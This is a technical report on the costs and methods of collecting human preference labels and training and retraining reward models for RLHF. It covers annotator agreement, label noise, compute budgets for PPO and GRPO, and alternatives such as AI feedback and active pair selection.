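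Six weeks is also a long time for a reward model, given how quickly Meta's chat-character reward models lost accuracy on new batches. If annotators compare the same policy's answers for the whole contract, the data may be partly out of date by the end. Switching to a newer policy during the contract avoids this but makes the batches harder to compare.

Cost estimates for larger projects are very uncertain. In 2023, Lambert estimated that Meta had spent about $20 million on preference data for Llama 2. Within days he cut this to about $8 million, explaining in *Llama 2 follow-up*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, that he had confused prompts with conversation turns. There are about four turns per prompt, so dividing his first estimate by four would have given $5 million. He doesn't explain the difference in the post.

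Meta collected the data in 14 stages, so $8 million would be about $570,000 per stage. That is close to the figure Lambert gives for a typical contract, but he is also the source of the $8 million figure, so the match isn't independent evidence for either. Anyone citing a data total for such a project should say whether it counts prompts, turns or pairs.

### A budget for 10,000 pairs

The published rates and the specialist example give these budgets:

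| Basis | Price per pair | Cost of 10,000 pairs | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, lowest | $0.10 | $1,000 | One label on an existing pair |
| Liu and colleagues, highest | $0.70 | $7,000 | One label on an existing pair |
| Banerjee and colleagues | $1.30 | $13,000 | One crowdworker's time |
| The same rate, three to five labels | $3.90–$6.50 | $39,000–$65,000 | Several crowdworkers' time |
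| Specialist example, three labels | $25 | $250,000 | Specialists' time at an assumed $50 an hour |

A $500,000 contract that delivers 10,000 usable pairs costs $50 per pair, which is plausible for specialists once management and discarded batches are included. If it delivers 100,000, the price falls to $5, which is plausible for crowdworkers if each pair is labeled several times. At $1.30 per pair, the same money would buy about 385,000 pairs, but with only one label each and no money for management or discarded work.

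The yearly total matters more for a team that retrains regularly. Collecting 10,000 new pairs every month would cost $156,000 a year at $1.30 per pair, and $3 million a year in the specialist example. Labeling speed can also be a limit. At the pace of the Skywork annotators, 10,000 labels would take three to five weeks, so a monthly cycle would keep a team of that size constantly busy.

### How often annotators agree

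Cheap labels are not worth buying if they are often wrong. Preferences have no known correct answers to check labels against, so developers usually judge labels by how often people agree on them.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports 63% average agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers. Papers often quote this figure, and Banerjee and colleagues cite it as agreement among annotators rather than between researchers and crowdworkers. About 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the data. Anthropic assessed them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and didn't filter them by agreement.

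Training labellers and keeping them in contact with the researchers can raise agreement between the two groups. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an early project in which labellers and researchers chose the same answer out of four only 38% or 46% of the time, depending on the task, while the researchers agreed with each other 60% of the time. A later team gave its labellers detailed onboarding, regular feedback and direct contact with the researchers. Those labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Disagreement among the researchers probably left little room for better labellers to raise agreement further.

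Asking annotators about one quality at a time also helps. A question that combines helpfulness and harmlessness leaves each annotator to decide how much risk a useful answer can justify. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time on the combined question, but 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately. The team also inspected a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of those from the separate questions, but less than 80% of those from the combined one.

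The choice of annotators also matters. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), two groups judged 209 pairs of answers and could call the answers equal. Trained in-house annotators matched an AI's labels 64% of the time, and people hired from the general public matched them 44% of the time. The groups clearly judged differently, but this doesn't prove that the in-house group was more accurate, because the AI may have been wrong.

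Newer agreement figures are somewhat higher. *Human or Synthetic?* reports that two of its authors judged model answers themselves and agreed on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons but only 60% of the summaries. Each task had 50 comparisons, so the margins of error exceed 10 points. When people relabelled the Skywork data without AI tools, they matched the original labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones.

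HelpSteer3 reports a much more impressive weighted kappa of 0.89, but Wang and colleagues calculated it after keeping only the three closest labels for each pair and removing pairs on which even those three differed widely. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The 0.89 therefore measures how closely the labels in the published data agree, and is weak evidence of how often the annotators agreed before the filtering.

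Vendors may also train annotators to judge differently. Annotators from one of the two companies mostly called one answer "better", while those from the other mostly gave ratings close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest training could explain this, though the second group's prompts may also have been easier. A team that changes vendors between rounds could mistake this kind of difference for a change in its model.

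### What disagreement does to the reward model

Agreement rates make labels look worse than they are, because either person can be the one who made the mistake. Suppose each annotator independently picks the better answer with probability $q$. Two annotators then agree with probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2.$$

Agreement of 73% corresponds to $q=0.84$, or about one wrong label in six, and agreement of 63% to about one in four. These figures are rough because real pairs vary in difficulty, but they are consistent with *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which cites noise rates above 20% in many preference datasets.

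Wrong labels limit how accurate a reward model can appear. If 84% of the test labels are right, even a perfect reward model scores only 84%. In his 2023 post, Lambert put reward models' usual accuracy on held-out comparisons at 65% to 75% and blamed the noisy mixture of people's preferences.

*How Humans Help LLMs* models a careless annotator as someone who considers a pair properly with probability $\eta$ and otherwise flips a coin. Suppose careful people prefer answer A to answer B 95% of the time, which corresponds to a Bradley-Terry score gap of 2.94. If $\eta=0.8$, the labels favour A only 86% of the time, and the gap shrinks to 1.82. The better answer still gets the higher score, but the reward model needs more labels to learn this reliably, about $1/\eta^2$ times as many (56% more) for close comparisons. If fully careful labels also cost $1.30, a $1.30 label from this annotator is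 therefore worth at most $0.83.

Disagreement does more harm when it comes from people who want different things. In early experiments, the Skywork team found preliminary evidence that reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues, such as whether an answer was plain text. If half the annotators want detail and half want brevity, their labels on that question cancel out, so accidental patterns have more influence on the scores. Writing down the intended preference for each pair reduced the problem.

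Developers can discard the pairs on which people disagree, as NVIDIA did, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a case in which removing low-confidence pairs generally didn't improve the reward model. Filtering may be especially unhelpful for GRPO, because annotators are most likely to disagree about similar answers, so a strict filter removes much of the relevant training data. Collecting more labels on close pairs costs more but keeps those pairs in the data.

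### Checking annotators and paying for accuracy

A company can check annotators by having an expert relabel some of their work. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, even an ideal test needed roughly 100 to 500 of these checks per annotator on three of the four datasets studied. When a comparison is close, a careful annotator will often disagree with the expert, so a careless one is hard to spot. The fourth dataset, from Skywork, needed far fewer checks because most of its pairs had a clear winner. If an annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, a few hundred weekly checks could cost so much that the company might as well hire the experts to label the data.

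The alternative that the paper proposes is to show annotators some pairs twice. A careful person should usually make the same choice both times, whatever the expert would have chosen. The probability of a matching label is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,\eta(1-\delta),$$

where $\delta$ allows for careful people who sometimes change their minds. With $\delta=0.1$, a fully careful annotator repeats 95% of their choices, and one who flips a coin on a fifth of the pairs repeats 86%.

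On a task where careful annotators agree with the expert 73% of the time, the careless annotator would agree about 68% of the time. To tell the two apart with a 5% chance of error either way, a company would need about 1,050 expert checks but only about 110 repeated pairs.

Repeating pairs doesn't reveal a consistent shortcut, because someone who always picks the longer answer will give the same label every time. Swapping the order of the answers exposes people who always pick the first one, but not those who choose by length or formatting. Experts still need to check some labels, preferably on pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

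Companies can also tie pay to these checks. *How Humans Help LLMs* compares a fixed bonus for passing a threshold with pay that rises steadily with the share of checks passed. Under either scheme, the company does worse than if it could observe quality directly, but this loss shrinks as the number of checks $n$ grows. The loss is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ with the fixed bonus and $1/n$ with rising pay, so going from 100 checks to 400 cuts it by 56% and 75% respectively. The paper proves that no contract reduces the loss at a faster rate than rising pay.

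The theorem assumes that annotators choose only how much care to take. In practice, paying for consistency also gives them a reason to apply a simple rule to every pair, and a reward model would learn that rule from their labels. A safer scheme would base part of the pay on expert-checked pairs in which one response is clearly better, because a careful annotator would have little reason to disagree with the expert.

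## What does it take to run and retrain a reward model?

New preference labels have no effect until a team trains a reward model on them and runs reinforcement learning again. The reward model accounts for little of the computing this takes. It stays frozen during reinforcement learning and processes each finished answer in a single pass, while the policy needs a pass for every token it writes. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason scoring takes so much less computing than generation.

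### Memory for 8B models

PPO holds four models in memory. Training updates the policy and the value model, while the reference model and reward model stay frozen. GRPO has no value model, so it holds three models and trains only the policy.

A frozen model needs only its weights, but a model in training also needs gradients and optimiser states. *HybridFlow* (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the system behind verl, a widely used open training library. The system stores weights as 16-bit numbers, and gradients and optimiser states as 32-bit numbers. A frozen model therefore takes 2 bytes per parameter, while a model in training with the usual Adam optimiser takes 18: 2 for the weight, 4 for the gradient, and 12 for a full-precision copy of the weight and two running averages.

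| Model (8B parameters) | Trained? | Bytes per parameter | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Yes | 18 | 144 GB | 144 GB |
| Value model | Yes | 18 | 144 GB | none |
| Reference model | No | 2 | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Reward model | No | 2 | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Total | | | 320 GB | 176 GB |

Dropping the value model saves 144 GB, or 45%. A GRPO run without a KL penalty can also drop the reference model, which saves another 16 GB. Lambert's total of 56 GB for four 7B models counts only the weights, so the value model looks like a quarter of the total.

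PPO's 320 GB would exactly fill four 80 GB GPUs, leaving no room for the intermediate results of training or for the cache that the policy builds as it generates text. Teams therefore use more GPUs or move some of the data to CPU memory. Moving the optimiser states there frees up to 96 GB for each 8B model being trained.

GRPO loses some of its memory savings because it samples a group of answers to each prompt. A model with the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B caches about 0.13 MB per token, so eight answers of 1,000 tokens need about 1 GB. At 16,000 tokens each, they need 17 GB, slightly more than the model's weights. Generating the answers a few at a time saves memory but takes longer.

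The number of answers per step is the number of prompts times the group size, as verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* documentation explains. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), generation time for a 1.5B model grew in proportion to the number of answers once batches were large enough, and made up at least half of training time. Sampling eight answers to each of 1,024 prompts therefore takes roughly eight times as long as sampling one. A team can instead sample eight answers to each of 128 prompts, which takes about as long as sampling one answer to each of 1,024 but covers fewer prompts.

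PPO also takes extra time because it must run and train the value model. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026), adding a learned value model to GRPO increased training time by about a quarter. GRPO certainly uses less memory than PPO, but whether it is faster depends on how many answers it samples.

### Where generation, scoring and training run

Memory bandwidth limits generation, while arithmetic speed limits training, so the two work best with the model split across GPUs in different ways. Sheng and colleagues give the example of a 7B policy on eight GPUs. Training may split the model into eight parts, but generation can run faster with four copies, each split across two GPUs. After every update, the system has to rearrange the weights or send them to other GPUs. For a 70B policy, this means moving 140 GB, which takes up to 36% of the step when generation and training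 use separate GPUs.

*OpenRLHF* gives each model its own GPUs by default. In its test with a 7B model on 16 GPUs, four trained the policy, four trained the value model, two held the reference model, two held the reward model, and four generated answers. It generates answers with vLLM, a fast inference library, and trains with DeepSpeed, which spreads a model's training data across GPUs.

verl supports this layout but can also put all the models on the same GPUs and run them in turn. Sheng and colleagues found that sharing was fastest on 16 to 64 GPUs, because every GPU had work at each stage. With 13B models on 128 GPUs, separate placement won. The best split gave 64 GPUs to the policy, 32 to the value model and 16 each to the reference and reward models. The batch size was fixed, so sharing all 128 GPUs would have left each with little work relative to the time spent communicating.

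Published timings show how little of a step goes to scoring. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollPacker*, timed GRPO on a 14B policy with a 7B language model as the judge, and *DistFlow* (2025) timed verl on grade-school maths:

| Run | Generation | Scoring | Weight updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *OpenRLHF*, PPO, 7B | 56% | 7% | 36% |
| *OpenRLHF*, PPO, 70B | 50% | 7% | 40% |
| *RollPacker*, GRPO, 14B | 71% | 7% | 22% |
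| *DistFlow*, GRPO in verl | 22% | 1% | 35% |

The OpenRLHF scoring figures also include the reference model's and value model's passes. In the verl run, most of the remaining time went to recomputing log-probabilities. Sending data to the GPUs took 83 of the step's 192 seconds across several stages, so the software can affect step time as much as the algorithm does.

These shares depend heavily on answer length. In *History Rhymes* (2025), generation took 84% to 91% of the time when answers could reach 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. Much of that time is spent waiting for the longest answers. In the *RollPacker* workloads, three quarters of the answers were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, but a few ran to 16,000, and the GPUs that finished early sat idle until those were done.

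Scoring takes longer if the reward model is generative, meaning it writes out its reasoning before giving a score. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), a training step took 313 seconds with rule-based rewards and 563 seconds with a language model as judge. Running the judge while the policy was still generating other answers cut this to 449 seconds, and a faster judge cut it to 337. In *RRC* (2026), a training run took 8.2 hours with an ordinary reward model and 10.5 hours with a generative one.

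With a generative reward model, the number of GPUs each job needs also changes within a step. *Efficient Resource-Shiftable RL Post-training with Generative Rewards* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that moves GPUs between generation, scoring and training as the load shifts. Its throughput was 1.5 to 2.05 times that of fixed layouts.

### The retraining cycle, job by job

Scripts can do most of a retraining cycle, but several kinds of mistake pass every automatic check and appear only in the finished policy.

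| Job | Can a script do it? | Where a mistake shows up |
|---|---|---|
| Sample from the current policy | Yes | Final policy, if the server had old weights |
| Label the pairs | No, if the labels are human | Agreement checks; a shared bias only in the final policy |
| Merge with old data | Partly; people decide which old labels still hold | Final policy, if old and new standards conflict |
| Train the reward model | Yes | Training loss and held-out accuracy |
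| Test on held-out pairs | Yes | Final policy, if the test pairs are unrepresentative |
| Check length and style bias | Yes, for known biases | Final policy, for any other bias |
| Reset the reward scale and KL coefficient | Yes | KL divergence early in the run |
| Rerun reinforcement learning | Yes, but people should read samples | Charts, or only the final policy |
| Compare policies | Partly | Tests with real users |

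**Sampling.** The team saves a snapshot of the policy and samples at least two answers to each prompt for annotators to compare, using the same prompt format and length limit as in reinforcement learning. If the server still holds outdated weights, no error appears and the answers look plausible, so annotators can spend weeks comparing answers from the wrong model. *What Broke & Why* warns about the same fault during training, where outdated weights on the generation server produce rollouts from a different policy than the loss assumes. The team can catch the fault by recomputing the log-probabilities of a few answers under the intended snapshot and comparing them with the server's.

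When a team merges preference data, it should record which policy, labelling guide and vendor produced each pair, so that it can find the affected labels if the standard changes later. It should also put all the pairs for a given prompt in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise the reward model can score well on the test by remembering prompts from training.

**Training.** The team normally tries several learning rates and random seeds. The standard advice has been to make one pass over the data, but *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that a second pass sometimes helped. Eight of its 18 best reward models were trained for two passes.

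**Testing.** Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy can mislead unless the test set contains new pairs built from the training prompts and the current policy's answers, so the team should test on such pairs. It can report accuracy on older pairs separately. With only 1,000 test pairs and an accuracy of 72%, the margin of error is almost 3 percentage points, so a one-point gain may be chance.

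**Checking for bias.** A script can check for length bias by splitting the test pairs by whether the better answer is the longer one. Suppose the longer answer is better in 63% of pairs. A reward model could get 85% of those right and only 50% of the rest, and its overall accuracy would still be 72%. The script can also pad an answer or turn its prose into bullet points, then check whether the score rises. These tests find only the biases that someone thought to look for.

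**Resetting the scale.** Two reward models trained on similar data can give scores with very different spreads. If the new model's scores for the same answers vary twice as much as the old one's, PPO's KL penalty becomes half as strong relative to the reward. To correct this, the team can halve the new scores or double the KL coefficient. Standard GRPO removes this difference in scale within each group of answers, but Dr. GRPO doesn't. The team also needs to check any fixed penalty, such as one for unfinished answers, against the new scores.

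Besides masking mistakes, Lambert gives another example of a bug that leaves training running normally. The code uses outdated log-probabilities as the current ones, so the probability ratio stays near 1 and clipping never takes effect.

Finally, the team compares the new policy with the deployed one, ideally using human raters who don't know which policy wrote which response. If people prefer the new policy 55% of the time, the team needs about 800 comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting that preference. An automatic judge is cheaper, but it may share the reward model's biases. The comparison should also cover skills that the new labels weren't meant to change. *Rufus-Air* compares each stage after supervised fine-tuning with the checkpoint it started from, because every later stage updates the same weights and can undo earlier gains.

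### Compute costs beside labelling costs

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) gives a rare published price for fine-tuning. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples took about one hour on a GPU that rents for $1.75 an hour, or $0.000175 per example. The paper's printed figure of $0.00001 per example is too low by a factor of 17.5. At $1.30 per human label, 10,000 labels cost $13,000, about 7,400 times as much as the GPU rental.

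However, the run used short maths problems and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. It did not train a reward model, which has to process two answers per pair, often long ones.

By a rough calculation, full training still costs little. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Pairs as long as those in HelpSteer3 contain roughly 2,150 tokens, counting the conversation once for each answer. One pass over 10,000 of them with an 8B model therefore takes about $10^{18}$ operations, or 43 minutes of GPU time at 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic speed for an H100. At an assumed $3 an hour, this costs about $2. Retraining on 500,000 old and new pairs would cost about $110, so there is no need to leave out old data to save money on compute.

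Rerunning reinforcement learning costs much more than training the reward model. *OpenRLHF* needed 471 seconds on 16 GPUs to process 1,024 prompts with 7B models. At that speed, the 80,000 prompts in its PPO experiment would take 164 GPU-hours, or about $490 at $3 an hour. With 70B models, the same number of prompts would take about 3,100 GPU-hours and cost $9,400, close to the price of 10,000 crowdworker labels. These timings are from 2024, and newer software is faster, but longer answers would raise the cost. Labelling is therefore the largest expense for small models, but the reinforcement learning run can cost about as much for large ones.

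Updating the reward model during reinforcement learning also takes more time than retraining it between runs. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) timed PRIME, a method that keeps training a reward model alongside the policy. Each PRIME step took 1,068 seconds, including 475 seconds to compute rewards and advantages, while a step of plain GRPO took 272 seconds.

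### Why a benchmark can't pick the better reward model

A new reward model that scores higher on a public benchmark may still train a worse policy. *RewardBench 2* tests whether a reward model can pick the best of four answers. Malik and colleagues found that its scores were a good guide for best-of-16 sampling, though, with a correlation of 0.87 with results on other tasks across 113 reward models.

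For PPO, a reward model's benchmark score was useful only for ruling out weak models. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8B policy with 17 reward models and measured its average score on nine tasks. The policy started at 54.1, and a version trained directly on preference pairs, without a reward model, reached 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that scored about the same as that version.

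Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse. They had started from a different model than the policy, or had learned from different kinds of prompts than PPO used. Malik and colleagues therefore advise teams to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model and data instead of downloading the reward model.

A mismatch doesn't always prevent improvement, though. *Rufus-Air* improved a GLM policy considerably with a reward model built on Qwen3, although only after the team found suitable prompts. The nine tasks also mostly tested skills such as maths and coding, so they may have missed differences in tone or style between the trained policies.

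*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper contrast between Qwen3-8B policies trained with two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on other tests while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

Both reward models often chose the right answer for the wrong reason. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B's reasons didn't match the reference explanation in 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. For example, when a user says that a presentation went terribly, the better reply is the sympathetic one, but a reward model may choose it because it contains a bulleted list. Policies trained on such judgements can learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

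Training the judge further can raise its accuracy without improving the policy. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to pick the right answers, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose from 82.7% to 89.2%, but the policy trained with it averaged 57.6 across eight tests, versus 58.1 with the untrained judge. When they rewarded the judge only if both its choice and its reasons were right, its accuracy was similar, at 89.8%, but the policy averaged 59.7.

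Across all the reward models tested, benchmark accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policy (0.22 to 0.38). A stricter score that also required sound reasons correlated much more strongly (0.92 to 0.96). The difference is probably exaggerated, because there were only a few reward models and most had similar accuracies. The stricter score also depends on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and decided whether the reasons matched them.

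An ordinary reward model does not explain its scores, so a team has to look for the same problem by editing answers and rescoring them, or by training a policy. Benchmarks and held-out pairs can eliminate weak candidates cheaply. The team can then run a short round of reinforcement learning with each remaining candidate and compare the resulting policies. With 7B models, each trial on 10,000 prompts would take about 20 GPU-hours at OpenRLHF's speed and cost roughly $60.

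## How far can the need for human labels be cut while keeping a learned reward model?

A team that wants to keep its reward model but spend less on human labels has three options. It can use a language model to do the labelling, get more out of each human label, or reuse existing comparisons.

### Human and AI labels for the same money

A language model can compare two answers for about a cent. Researchers call training on these comparisons reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and Anthropic's Constitutional AI popularised it in 2022. Banerjee and colleagues compared human and AI labels on the same dollar budget, whereas earlier studies usually compared equal numbers of each and so ignored the difference in price.

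They trained three base models (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) on two tasks, answering helpfully and summarising Reddit posts. For the synthetic pairs, an 8B model wrote the conversations and posts, plus two answers to each. A 32B judge compared the answers 32 times in random order, and the majority vote became the label. A pair cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation, compared with an estimated $1.30 for a human pair. Judging made up about 99% of the synthetic cost, so using one vote would have cut the price of a helpfulness pair to about $0.0005.

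The human pairs came from existing datasets, including HelpSteer3 for helpfulness and OpenAI's TL;DR comparisons for summaries. Budgets ranged from $100 to $1,000 for both human and synthetic data, and human data was also tested at $13,000. $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs. For each of 2,048 test prompts, another AI judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared each trained model's answer with the preferred answer in the test set.

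Synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget where both were tested. Most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars of data, and adding more sometimes made results worse. At the $1,000 tier, for example, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%.

Models trained on up to $1,000 worth of human preference data from HelpSteer3 stayed close to their untrained baselines. At $13,000, which pays for 10,000 pairs, human data overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summarisation, human data never caught up with synthetic data, and Llama's win rate reached 59% with human data and 72% with synthetic data. Qwen's win rate on summaries fell from 41% to 20% after training on 230 human-labelled pairs, and it took about 6,000 pairs to recover.

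Human data also varied a lot in quality. Models trained on SHP, a dataset that infers preferences from Reddit votes, scored lower on helpfulness than their untrained baselines, and standard cleaning didn't fix this.

Nearly every mixture of human and synthetic data did worse than the better of the two sources alone. A human helpfulness pair costs about 130 times as much as a synthetic one, so spending 1% of $13,000 on synthetic data and the rest on human data gives about 12,700 synthetic pairs and 9,900 human ones. Mixing may have failed because the training treated both kinds of label as equally trustworthy. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses a small human-labelled set to correct the AI judge's bias, and reports better results than simple mixing.

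### Why these results may not carry over to reward models

The $13,000 figure for human data is probably too low, because it assumes one crowdworker label per pair. HelpSteer3 used multiple specialist labels per pair, and a realistic price for those would increase the cost advantage of AI labels.

The AI judge is a bigger concern, since it may share the preferences of the AI that labelled the data. Banerjee and colleagues checked it against two people on 50 helpfulness comparisons. It agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, slightly less often than the two people agreed with each other. For summaries, they instructed the judge to put conciseness and clean formatting first and to ignore whether a summary sounded human. Models trained on synthetic summaries wrote an average of 92 tokens, compared with 213 for those trained on human-labelled ones, so some of the gap on summaries may come from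 the judge's instructions.

The study also never trains a reward model. It uses supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on a fixed set of preference pairs. In PPO or GRPO, a reward model has to score new answers, and training pushes the policy towards any that it scores too highly. A judge's bias could therefore do more damage there than it did in this study.

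AI labels helped a reward model much less in tests by Liu and colleagues, who made the Skywork models. They started with a reward model trained on a carefully checked seed set and added more preference pairs from public data. When language models alone filtered the new pairs, the reward model's average benchmark score rose by 0.1 points. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Showing the language models similar human-labeled pairs before they judged each new one raised the score 0.9 points more than AI filtering alone.

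These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the team couldn't afford to use the strongest reasoning models at scale, so a current judge may well do better. The seed model was also already good, so AI labels may be enough to train a first reward model but add little to one already trained on careful human labels.

### Updating after every small batch

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report that their method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a conventional pipeline that used 200,000. At $1.30 each, the comparisons would cost less than $26,000 instead of $260,000.

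The conventional pipeline, which the paper calls offline RLHF, collects all comparisons of the starting policy's answers before training the reward model. The new method works through the prompts 64 at a time. The policy, a 9B Gemma model, writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the algorithm picks two for comparison. The reward model takes a training step on the 64 new choices, the policy takes steps using the updated reward model, and the improved policy answers the next batch. The labels therefore always compare answers from the current policy.

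The method picks the two answers by estimating how uncertain the reward model is. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each with different random starting weights. Each network predicts which answer in a pair will win, and the method chooses the pair on which the predictions vary most.

Suppose all 100 networks give an answer a 50% chance of winning. The variance is zero, and a label would teach the model little, because the two answers are probably about equally good. If half the networks give 90% and the other half give 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and a label would show which half is right. For one prompt asking whether a comment was positive or negative, the least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

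The policy update is a policy gradient, with this multiplier in place of the usual advantage:

$$p_\phi(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12+\epsilon.$$

Here $p_\phi$ is the reward model's probability that answer $y$ beats answer $y'$, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that the paper calls an affirmative nudge. Without the nudge, the policy improved for a while and then collapsed. A lower learning rate or an earlier checkpoint avoided the collapse but gave worse results.

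The nudge probably helps by making the update less symmetrical. If $y$ has a 60% chance of winning, the multipliers without the nudge are +0.1 for $y$ and −0.1 for $y'$. Lowering the probability of $y'$ shifts probability to other text, which may be worse. With a nudge of 0.02, the multipliers become +0.12 and −0.08, so on balance the update reinforces text that the policy already writes.

In their abstract, Asghari and colleagues also project a thousandfold gain, with 1 million labels matching 1 billion. They extrapolated this from curves fitted to each method's win rates. They had only 200,000 training prompts, with one comparison each, so the offline curve would have to hold for 5,000 times as many labels as they tested. This makes the projection an unsound basis for planning a budget.

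Even the tenfold gain comes from simulated labels. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback supplied every preference label and also evaluated the final policies. The labels were sampled from its predicted probabilities, so they were noisy. But as with the simulated labeller in the iterated RLHF experiments, the model's standard never changed and its biases counted as correct.

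Human labellers would also slow the method down. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes about 310 rounds, and training has to wait for each one. The waiting would total about 52 hours if annotators returned each batch in ten minutes, or six years if a vendor delivered one batch a week. A real team would use larger batches and give up some of the gain. The paper's periodic version, which retrained from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons, still did much better than offline RLHF.

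### Whether it pays to choose the pairs

It is less clear how much the choice of pairs matters. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random pairs with actively selected ones in online DPO, which labels the current policy's answers as training proceeds. Active selection didn't improve win rates and made each cycle about 20 times slower, though it prevented some collapses in the weakest model, Gemma-2B. The selection rule used the policy's own probabilities instead of an ensemble of reward models, and the largest model tested had 7B parameters, so the result doesn't directly contradict DeepMind's.

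In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested several rules on the same prompts. Thirty language models wrote the candidate answers, and an AI judge supplied most of the labels. The researchers used each resulting dataset to train a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows gains over the starting model in percentage points. The policy's gain is an average over four tests, and the reward model's gain is measured on RewardBench 2.

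| How the pair is chosen | Policy trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty about the winner | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always a 32B model's answer over a 0.6B model's | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Choosing the most uncertain pair, the rule closest to DeepMind's, did worse than random selection for DPO. For reward models it did 1.9 points better than random selection, just under the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. DeepMind's tenfold gain may therefore come largely from its frequent updates.

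The rule of choosing pairs with a large gap in quality did well on both measures, though it saved far fewer labels for reward models than for DPO. With DPO, 5,000 to 10,000 chosen pairs beat 60,000 random ones. A reward model needed about 40,000 chosen pairs, about a third fewer, to match one trained on the full dataset without active selection. For GRPO the benefit could be smaller still, because a reward model learns little from pairs with a large gap about ranking the similar answers in a group.

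The last row of the table shows that the dataset that produced the best DPO policy also produced by far the worst reward model, so the fixed-budget study is weak evidence about reward models.

### Recording more than the choice

Teams can also learn more from each label by giving annotators better support. In Liu and colleagues' tests, labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had a short guideline for each pair, and by 3.2 points when they could also use search engines and language models to check answers. Labels made with more support cost more each, but a team may need fewer of them.

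Response times are a cheaper source of information, because labelling software can record them automatically. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts each annotator's choices by speed and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger score gaps. Sorting each annotator's choices separately keeps slow readers from seeming indecisive. On simulated choices and times, the method matched ordinary Bradley-Terry training with 61% to 83% of the data. Real response times also depend on the length of the answers, so a team would need to compare times across texts of similar length and difficulty.

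### Reusing public comparisons

Public datasets already contain millions of preference pairs, but training on more of them doesn't necessarily improve a reward model. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million uncurated pairs, their reward model was no better than the initial one. Curated data worked better. An early version of their 8B model, trained on about 290,000 curated pairs (1.8% of a pool of 16 million), beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70B parameters.

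The curation starts with a small set of pairs that people have checked. The team trains a reward model, finds the checked pairs that the model gets wrong or is unsure about, and retrieves similar pairs from the pool. The team retrieves eight for each checked pair that the model gets wrong and one for each that it gets right with 90% confidence. Language models then label the retrieved pairs, using human-labelled examples as a guide, and the cycle repeats.

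After eight rounds and about a million pairs, reward models and language models check the remaining public pairs for consistency without human involvement. The final dataset has 26 million pairs, about 260 times the roughly 100,000 human labels that guided its selection. The 290,000 pairs still depended on those labels, and Liu and colleagues say that fully automatic curation didn't give satisfactory results.

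These gains are on reward model benchmarks, and Malik and colleagues found that a higher benchmark score often makes no difference to a policy trained with PPO. Public pairs reflect general preferences, so they suit a team that wants broadly helpful answers, as Rufus-Air's use of a finished Skywork model shows. But a reward model can't learn a company's new rules on refusals from them.

### Adapting to a new preference from a few examples

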